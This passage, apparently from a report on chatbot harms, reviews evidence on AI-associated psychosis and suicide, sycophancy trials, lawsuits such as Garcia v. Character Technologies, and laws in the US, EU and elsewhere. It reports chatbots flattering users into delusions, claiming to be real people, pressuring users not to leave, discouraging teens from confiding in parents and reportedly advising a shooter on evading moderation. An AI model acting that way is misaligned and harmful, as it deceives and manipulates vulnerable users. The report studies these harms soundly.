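Such a rise would be hard to see mainly because suicide rates also change for other reasons. The US rate rose by 37% between 2000 and 2018, before ChatGPT existed, according to *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*. That is about 1.8% a year. Random variation is a smaller problem, since it would normally move a total of 90,000 by only about 600 in either direction.

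Chatbots may also prevent some suicides. Thirty of the students who used Replika said it had kept them from killing themselves. If chatbots caused 3,000 suicides a year and prevented 3,000 others, the total number of suicides would not change.

### New illness, worse illness or a new place to talk

Some doctors think chatbots can contribute to psychosis in people who have never had it. In *You're Not Crazy*, Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe a woman with what they call new-onset AI-associated psychosis. Other doctors have reported that a man in his twenties, with no personal or family history of mental illness, became severely manic and deluded over eight weeks of intense ChatGPT use.

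Østergaard is mainly concerned about people who are already ill or becoming ill. He argues that chatbots tend to validate what users believe, which can strengthen an existing delusion. He thinks enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. The Vanderbilt records give some support to this view. Bergson and colleagues judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of their 28 patients and had set off new symptoms in only three previously healthy people. In six other patients, AI had become the subject of the delusion.

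These two views overlap. Mehta and colleagues point out that mild delusional beliefs are fairly common and become an illness partly when a person grows more convinced of them and more preoccupied with them. A chatbot that strengthened a harmless odd belief in this way would be both worsening an existing belief and causing a new illness.

A third possibility is that people who are already ill now talk to chatbots, without the chatbots making them worse. OpenAI comes closest to this view when it writes that distress is "universally present in human societies", so a growing user base will include more of it. But the company does not claim that its chatbot never makes anyone worse. In the Vanderbilt study, another 28 patients had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, which is some evidence that AI can appear in a patient's delusions without contributing to the illness.

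*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, concludes that the evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. The evidence does fall short of proof, but it supports some of the three explanations more strongly than others.

### What timing and earlier illness suggest

If a chatbot caused an illness, the conversations should have started before the illness. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl for whom they did. Her parents found thousands of messages going back three months before she went to hospital, including replies suggesting that she had supernatural powers. But she had also had a week of cold symptoms, confusion and no sleep, and she had a slight fever. The chatbot may have shaped what she believed while something else made her psychotic.

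Timing across many cases is also hard to interpret. Of the 28 Vanderbilt cases, 24 appeared in the records after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. That period covers about 57% of the study, so it would contain 16 cases if they were spread evenly. GPT-4o's sycophancy could explain the excess, but so could growth in the number of users and in doctors' interest. In the 185 reports, the harm most often began between April and September 2025, soon after OpenAI released its most sycophantic update and gave ChatGPT memory across chats. But the survey opened that August, and people tend to report recent events.

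Seventeen of the 28 Vanderbilt patients were having their first psychotic episode, compared with only 3 of 17 psychotic patients who had used AI for neutral purposes such as finding recipes. But most of the 28 had some psychiatric history, since 24 had a history of outpatient treatment and 25 had taken psychiatric medication. Bergson and colleagues judged that the records fit best with chatbots worsening an illness that had already begun, though they worked from doctors' notes, without the chat logs.

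The 185 reports are less useful on this point. Raters suspected a new mental illness in 83 of them, but they agreed only weakly (kappa 0.35). Fifty-three of the 83 were second-hand, and the form for second-hand reports did not ask about earlier diagnoses. Of the 95 people who wrote about themselves, 52 reported a psychiatric diagnosis, though only eight had a diagnosed psychotic disorder.

### Amount of use and what happens when it stops

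*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* notes that surveys have linked heavier chatbot use with worse mental health. Harm from chatbots could explain this link, but illness can also increase use. For example, a manic person may sleep very little and talk all night. In 42 of the 185 reports, the person used a chatbot for most of their waking hours or in repeated very long sessions, which could be a cause of illness, a symptom or both.

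Doctors often test whether a drug is causing a side effect by stopping it and sometimes restarting it. Pierre and colleagues' patient went through something similar by accident. She recovered in hospital while taking an antipsychotic. After she went home, her psychiatrist stopped the antipsychotic and restarted an antidepressant and a stimulant, and she resumed using ChatGPT. Three months later, she lost sleep while travelling and relapsed.

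Her recovery could have come from the antipsychotic, and her relapse from the lost sleep or the change of medication. When she relapsed, she was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate" than the earlier model. Sycophancy therefore does not obviously explain the relapse, although she had talked to the chatbot at length about whether a boy liked her. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient with a similar mixture of causes. The clinicians regarded the chatbot as one of several factors, but not the main one.

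### Trials of warmer and more sycophantic chatbots

Random assignment avoids the problem of ill people choosing to use chatbots more. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot tried to form a relationship with the user, on a scale from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm). For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

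The warmer versions made people 6 points sadder, on a 100-point scale, when conversations ended. Attachment peaked at a warmth strength of 0.5, and the typical model released in 2025 was already at about 0.3. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

The warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, 95% interval −0.05 to 0.05). This rules out a large average effect over a month but not severe harm to a few people. If one user in 1,000 got worse by 3 standard deviations, the average would change by only 0.003.

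Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested sycophancy more directly in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. People with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. The sycophantic chatbot group did not spend less time with other people.

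The effect is small, but it is evidence that a more agreeable chatbot can change how people feel about their relationships. The chatbots did not remember earlier conversations, so the trial may understate the effect of products that do. Neither trial tested whether anyone became deluded or suicidal.

### Studies that could separate the explanations

Researchers at two Californian universities plan to compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. The comparison could show whether a delusion appeared in the patient's messages before the chatbot endorsed it. A study of patients alone cannot show how many other users had similar conversations and stayed well. Researchers would need to link usage data from many consenting users, ill and healthy, to their health records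 to find that out.

AI companies could learn more from their own product changes. When a company has a less sycophantic model ready, it could give the model to a random half of users a few months early and compare the two halves. Unlike a trial that made a chatbot worse on purpose, this would only stagger the release of an improvement that everyone was going to get.

The main difficulty is size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in suicides, each group would need roughly this many users:

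n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the yearly suicide rates in the two groups. The table is based on a year of follow-up and an assumed rate of 9 per 100,000 in the group using the safer model.

| Extra risk with the more sycophantic model | Extra deaths a year among a billion users | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27,000 | 2.2 million |
| 10% | 9,000 | 18 million |
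| 3% | 2,700 | 196 million |

No university could run such a trial, but ChatGPT has enough users for all three. OpenAI would also need to know which users had died and how, so it would have to link accounts to death records in countries with different privacy laws. A trial that counted psychiatric hospital admissions could be far smaller, because they are much more common than suicides.

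## Lawsuits and laws on chatbot harms

A civil court can hold a company responsible for one death without statistics on millions of users. The plaintiff in an American civil case normally has to show only that their account is more likely true than not. But a judge must first decide whether the law allows the claim, and judges are still working out how rules made for books, cars and websites apply to chatbots.

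Megan Garcia's lawsuit over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer, led to one of the first detailed rulings on chatbot harms. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the lawsuit go ahead (*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, 2025). At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they would add up to a valid legal claim, so Conway did not decide whether Character.AI had harmed Setzer.

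### Whether a chatbot's output is protected speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech, and courts apply it to claims for damages as well as to criminal laws. Character.AI argued that Garcia's case should be dismissed on this ground. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* finds that a "mountain" of precedent supports the company's argument, since courts have repeatedly dismissed claims that a publisher's or technology company's words led a minor to suicide or murder.

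A chatbot is not a person and has no free speech rights of its own, so Character.AI relied on its users' right to receive what the chatbot writes. Conway agreed that the company could assert that right on their behalf. The Supreme Court had once let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of the young men it stopped from buying beer, and she thought Character.AI was in a similar position.

But she was not convinced that the users were receiving speech. The company compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects. Conway answered that games are protected because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, and that the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model do the same. She also drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform lets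 a language model decide which posts to remove. Conway left the question open, writing that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage.

The free speech group FIRE calls this analysis cursory in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, and in June 2025 it supported an early appeal on the point. The criticism has some merit. Someone who asks a chatbot about the French Revolution receives ideas, regardless of what produced the sentences. Developers also make choices about what their models express, as xAI did when it told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. But a company that claims a chatbot's answers as its own expression will find it harder to deny responsibility for them.

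### The *Hit Man* case

Even if chatbot output is speech, the First Amendment may not protect it. In 1993 a contract killer murdered three people in Maryland after using *Hit Man*, a murder manual. The victims' relatives sued its publisher, Paladin. A trial judge dismissed the case on free speech grounds, but a federal appeals court revived it in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997).

The appeals court distinguished arguing for crime from helping someone commit it. The First Amendment generally protects a person who writes that murder is justified, unless they are inciting an imminent crime. Someone who supplies detailed instructions in order to help murderers is aiding and abetting, which the First Amendment does not protect even when it is done through words. Paladin settled in 1999, before trial, and agreed to stop selling the book.

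*Rice* gives only limited help to people who sue AI companies. To get a quick ruling on free speech, Paladin had conceded that it intended criminals to use the manual and had assisted the killer. OpenAI has made no such concession, and almost all of ChatGPT's uses are lawful. The appeals court also warned that the First Amendment might bar liability where a publisher merely knew or could foresee that someone might misuse its information.

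Paladin never heard from the manual's reader, whereas a chatbot answers a particular person, who may have already stated their plans in the conversation. If a user says they plan to commit a murder and the chatbot then helps, its answer looks much more like assistance to a criminal than a published book does. But the company's state of mind is difficult to establish, because the chatbot may have processed the plan without any employee reading it.

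### Whether a chatbot is a defective product

American product liability law can make a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. Courts normally apply this law to objects such as cars and water heaters, but not to ideas or words. Character.AI argued that it provided a service, not a product.

Conway treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, but not for those about the ideas in its conversations. The design complaints were that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and had characters imitate human mannerisms. The table gives Conway's rulings on the main claims.

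| Garcia's claim | Ruling in May 2025 |
|---|---|
| Defective product | Allowed, for the app's design only |
| Negligence | Allowed, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control |
| Failure to warn | Allowed, because Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app had she known the dangers |
| Deceptive trade practices | Allowed, because characters allegedly insisted that they were real people |
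| Google aided and abetted Character.AI | Allowed, because Google allegedly knew of the defects and supplied computing tailored to the company |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed, because there was no physical contact and the conduct was not directed at Garcia herself |

A missing age check is clearly a matter of design rather than ideas, but sycophancy is much harder to classify. It comes largely from training, which suggests design, but it can do harm only through what the model writes, which suggests ideas. Many of the claims against OpenAI depend on how judges classify sycophancy.

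Other states may not follow Florida. Ayanian notes in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* that courts have usually treated software as a service, and cites a 1984 California ruling. That case was a tax dispute over programs on punch cards, so it is a weak guide to how a California judge will treat ChatGPT.

### What the Garcia ruling left undecided

The case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Other judges may find the ruling persuasive but do not have to follow it.

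Garcia's lawyers called the decision "truly historic" in Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025). The law professor Eric Goldman was more sceptical in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He predicted that the decision would encourage more lawsuits, and thought that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope or lead to so many claims that they destroyed the AI industry. More lawsuits have followed, but neither of the other outcomes has occurred. Settlements could leave both questions open for years, because a company that fears a bad precedent can pay to avoid one.

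Some early rulings are about procedure. *OpenAI Wants 'Parallel' ChatGPT Murder-Suicide Suit Tossed* (Kang, 2026) reported that OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss the suit by Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate, arguing that it largely repeated one that his mother's estate had filed in state court. The suit survived, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, but OpenAI's argument did not address whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths.

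### Whether Section 230 applies

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, protects websites from liability for what their users post. If someone publishes a threat on a social network, the victim generally cannot sue the network as though it had written the threat. The law does not protect a company for content that it created or helped to create.

A chatbot's replies do not fit this description well, because the company's own system writes them. Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, argues that AI companies cannot use Section 230 as a defence in wrongful death cases. Sam Altman seemed to agree in 2023, when he told a Senate hearing that he didn't think Section 230 was "even the right framework", according to Semafor.

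The defence might still work for text that users wrote. James Florence wrote the profiles of the chatbots that impersonated his victim, so a platform could argue that her address came from him. Sewell Setzer allegedly edited some of his character's replies, and those words would be his rather than Character.AI's. It is hard to identify another author for ordinary replies from ChatGPT.

### Whether the user's own act breaks the chain

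Courts have traditionally been reluctant to blame one person for another's suicide or crime. In Florida, a defendant is not liable for someone's suicide without a legal duty to prevent it. That duty usually falls on those with physical custody of the person, such as a hospital. Garcia accepted that Character.AI never had custody of her son. Conway instead found a duty under a Florida rule that anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others must take reasonable care to reduce it.

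Ayanian explains that California courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. A chatbot would not have to be the only cause. OpenAI's evidence that Adam Raine had been suicidal for years therefore does not defeat his parents' claim by itself, but it makes it harder for them to show that ChatGPT's contribution was substantial.

Population statistics would rarely settle such a case. Suppose that heavy use of a sycophantic chatbot raised the risk of suicide by 30%. Out of every 130 deaths among heavy users, 100 would have happened anyway. The chance that the chatbot made the difference in any one of them would be:

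30 ÷ 130 ≈ 23%

This figure is well short of "more likely than not", although a 30% increase in risk would be a public health disaster. The risk would have to more than double for the figure to pass 50%. A family therefore needs evidence about the particular person, and the chat logs are usually the best evidence available.

Murder cases also involve the killer's deliberate choice. In *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*, Vandana Joshi, whose husband died in the Florida State University shooting, is suing both OpenAI and the accused gunman. His guilt would not automatically clear the company, since more than one defendant can be responsible for the same death.

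California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, also bars a company that developed or used an AI system from defending itself by claiming that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still dispute causation on other grounds.

### When a company must warn others

Lawyers use "failure to warn" for two different complaints. Garcia claimed that Character.AI had not told parents about the app's dangers, which is a standard claim about a product. The families of people shot by ChatGPT users make the more unusual claim that OpenAI should have told the police about a customer.

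The closest precedent is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. OpenAI denies having any similar "special duty to warn" in its motion to dismiss the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). The motion became public almost in full on 7 December 2026.

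There are good reasons to treat therapists and OpenAI differently. A therapist knows the patient, has training in judging danger and sees a few dozen people, whereas OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users. A therapist's duty in California also depends on a threat against someone the therapist could identify, and a would-be school shooter may never name a victim. But OpenAI's staff had read Jesse Van Rootselaar's messages and discussed calling the police. A court could limit a duty to accounts that staff have reviewed and judged dangerous, so the company wouldn't have to monitor everyone. However, this might discourage companies from reviewing accounts at all.

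The motion also contains OpenAI's fullest account of the conversations. The company accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively and says ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. It also says that after an update in autumn 2025 she complained about the new model, wrote that she would switch to other AI tools, and cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90%. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) adds, however, that Mother Jones had reported that ChatGPT advised her on weapons and on evading OpenAI's moderation.

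The 1,800 refusals help OpenAI against the claim that its chatbot aided the shooter, though the chatbot may still have given some harmful answers among them. But they may weaken the company's defense on the duty to warn, because so many refusals to one user gave it many signs that something was wrong, even if some of the requests were for violent fiction.

OpenAI had made a similar argument in a Florida State case in September 2026, and had also claimed that it could not have known the gunman's plan. Joshi had anticipated this claim in her complaint, where she blames the company's ignorance on ChatGPT's design. She argues that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert someone when police might need to investigate "a specific plan for imminent harm to the public", according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. In response to the free speech defence,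 she argues that she is suing over OpenAI's conduct.

Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) objects that the chatbot seems to have given neutral information in response to questions that did not obviously reveal an intent to kill. If so, the kind of alert Joshi describes might never have gone off.

### Governments as plaintiffs

In June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI, two months after the state's attorney general announced a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's role in the university shooting. In September, he asked a judge to stop the company from developing new models until it had added safety measures (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*).

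On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued as well. Each filed in its own courts, but *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the states have the same lawyers and that their complaints have long passages in common. The states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to hurt themselves or others. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from confiding in their parents, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026).

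These are mainly consumer protection cases, so the states avoid some of the problems the families face. The states accuse OpenAI of selling a dangerous product while telling the public it was safe. They can try to prove that by comparing the company's public statements with what it knew, and they may not need to show that ChatGPT caused any particular death. New Mexico used this approach against Meta and won $375 million in penalties from a jury, and a judge added $567 million, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

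OpenAI may have a better defense than Meta did, because it has publicly admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations. This makes it harder to accuse OpenAI of hiding that fault after August 2025. But the admission could hurt the company in claims about the earlier period if documents show that it already knew.

In its defence, OpenAI points to parental controls and break reminders, and says teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average. But an average is a poor guide to the few who are most at risk, including heavy users like Adam Raine.

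The states want civil penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. That demand has little to do with the harms in the complaints, and a judge in a consumer protection case may be reluctant to grant it.

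### The European ban on manipulation

Lawsuits come after someone has been hurt. The European Union's AI Act tries to act earlier, by banning certain manipulative systems outright. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under Article 5, a regulator would have to establish each of the following:

1. **A technique.** The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
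2. **Impaired judgement.** These appreciably reduce a person's ability to make an informed decision, whether or not the company had that aim.
3. **A changed decision.** The person decides something they would not otherwise have decided.
4. **Significant harm.** The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or to others.

Significant harm would be hard to prove against the companion apps that pressured users not to log off. Their replies look manipulative and delayed people in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, but staying another minute or so is hardly significant harm. A regulator would need evidence of how such pressure affects a lonely user over months.

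A suicide after months of conversation has the reverse problem. The harm is beyond doubt, but the regulator would have to show that the person would have decided otherwise without the chatbot. It would also have to call the technique "purposefully" manipulative, but sycophancy is often an unintended by-product of training. The phrase "reasonably likely" helps, though, because a regulator could act on good evidence of risk before anyone died.

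A second ban in the same article covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation. It does not require a purposefully manipulative technique, so it may suit cases involving children better, but it also depends on significant harm.

European regulators can also use older laws. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million under EU privacy law, partly because Replika had no effective age checks, which was much easier to prove than manipulation.

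### California's companion law and newer rules elsewhere

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires specific safeguards rather than banning a harmful effect. The law defines a companion chatbot by its ability to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, so it could cover a general assistant that people use for companionship.

The operator must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must publish and follow a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users at risk to crisis services. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images for these users. From July 2027, the operator must also report each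 year how many crisis referrals it made.

A person injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A family could then argue that the operator hadn't followed its published procedure, which is easier to settle than whether a model was defective. Most of the deaths in the current lawsuits happened before the law took effect.

| Place | In force | Main requirements |
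|---|---|---|
| New York | 5 November 2025 | Companion operators must detect signs of suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services and regularly remind them that the chatbot is not human. Fines reach $15,000 a day |
| Illinois | August 2025 | Nobody may offer therapy by AI without a licensed professional. Fines reach $10,000 per violation |
| Australia | 9 March 2026 | Companion chatbots must keep sexual material and content encouraging self-harm away from children, using age checks. Fines reach A$49.5 million |

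In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed stricter duties for providers of AI that imitates human personality and offers emotional interaction. Under the draft measures, if a user explicitly threatened suicide, a human would have to take over the conversation and the provider would have to contact a guardian or emergency contact. Users would get a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and children would need a guardian's consent for emotional companionship. Providers could not obstruct users who wanted to leave, a rule that would cover manipulative farewells without requiring proof of harm.

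Having a person take over the chat might have helped Adam Raine more than another helpline number, but it would require trained staff at all hours, and they would handle many false alarms.

### Objections to liability and regulation

Free speech groups worry more about what companies would block to avoid lawsuits than about the worst conversations. If a company may have to pay damages whenever a dangerous person misuses an answer, it has a reason to refuse everyone's questions about history, medicine or crime. AEI also points out that Garcia wanted a court to order fundamental changes to Character.AI's chatbots, which would affect all the adults who used them lawfully.

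The best response is to regulate features that express no opinion, such as age checks and break reminders, which leave a chatbot free to discuss any subject. This approach works less well for sycophancy, because a court that ordered a model to disagree more often would be deciding what the model should write. A narrower rule against encouraging a user who has announced a plan to kill someone would restrict very little worthwhile speech.

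Most safeguards for children make privacy harder to protect, because the company has to find out which users are children. SB 243 avoids some of this problem by applying its rules on minors only when the operator knows the user's age, but that gives companies less reason to check. China's draft would intrude most on privacy, by having providers keep a contact for vulnerable users and call that person in a crisis. This would make some teenagers safer but put others in more danger if the contact was a parent they feared.

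The lawsuits expose private conversations. OpenAI tried to keep the quoted parts of Van Rootselaar's chats secret, citing her privacy, the police investigation and a federal law on stored messages. Judge Jacqueline Corley refused, allowing only small redactions, including some about living people. She noted that neither the Canadian police nor British Columbia's authorities had asked for secrecy, IT之家 reports. The public has a strong interest in checking both sides' claims about a mass shooting, but people who confide in a chatbot probably do not expect strangers to read their messages after they die.

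Another objection is that liability could deprive people of support. A company can be sued over a suicide that its chatbot allegedly encouraged, but it receives nothing when its chatbot prevents one, as thirty students said Replika did for them. The cheapest way for a company to respond is to end every conversation about suicide by giving the number of a crisis line, which would leave some users with nobody to talk to at that moment.

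The law can reduce this danger by judging how well a chatbot responds rather than whether it responds. SB 243 is only a modest start, because its annual reports will include the number of referrals but not their outcomes. By that measure, the many referrals that OpenAI says ChatGPT gave Adam Raine would count as a success.
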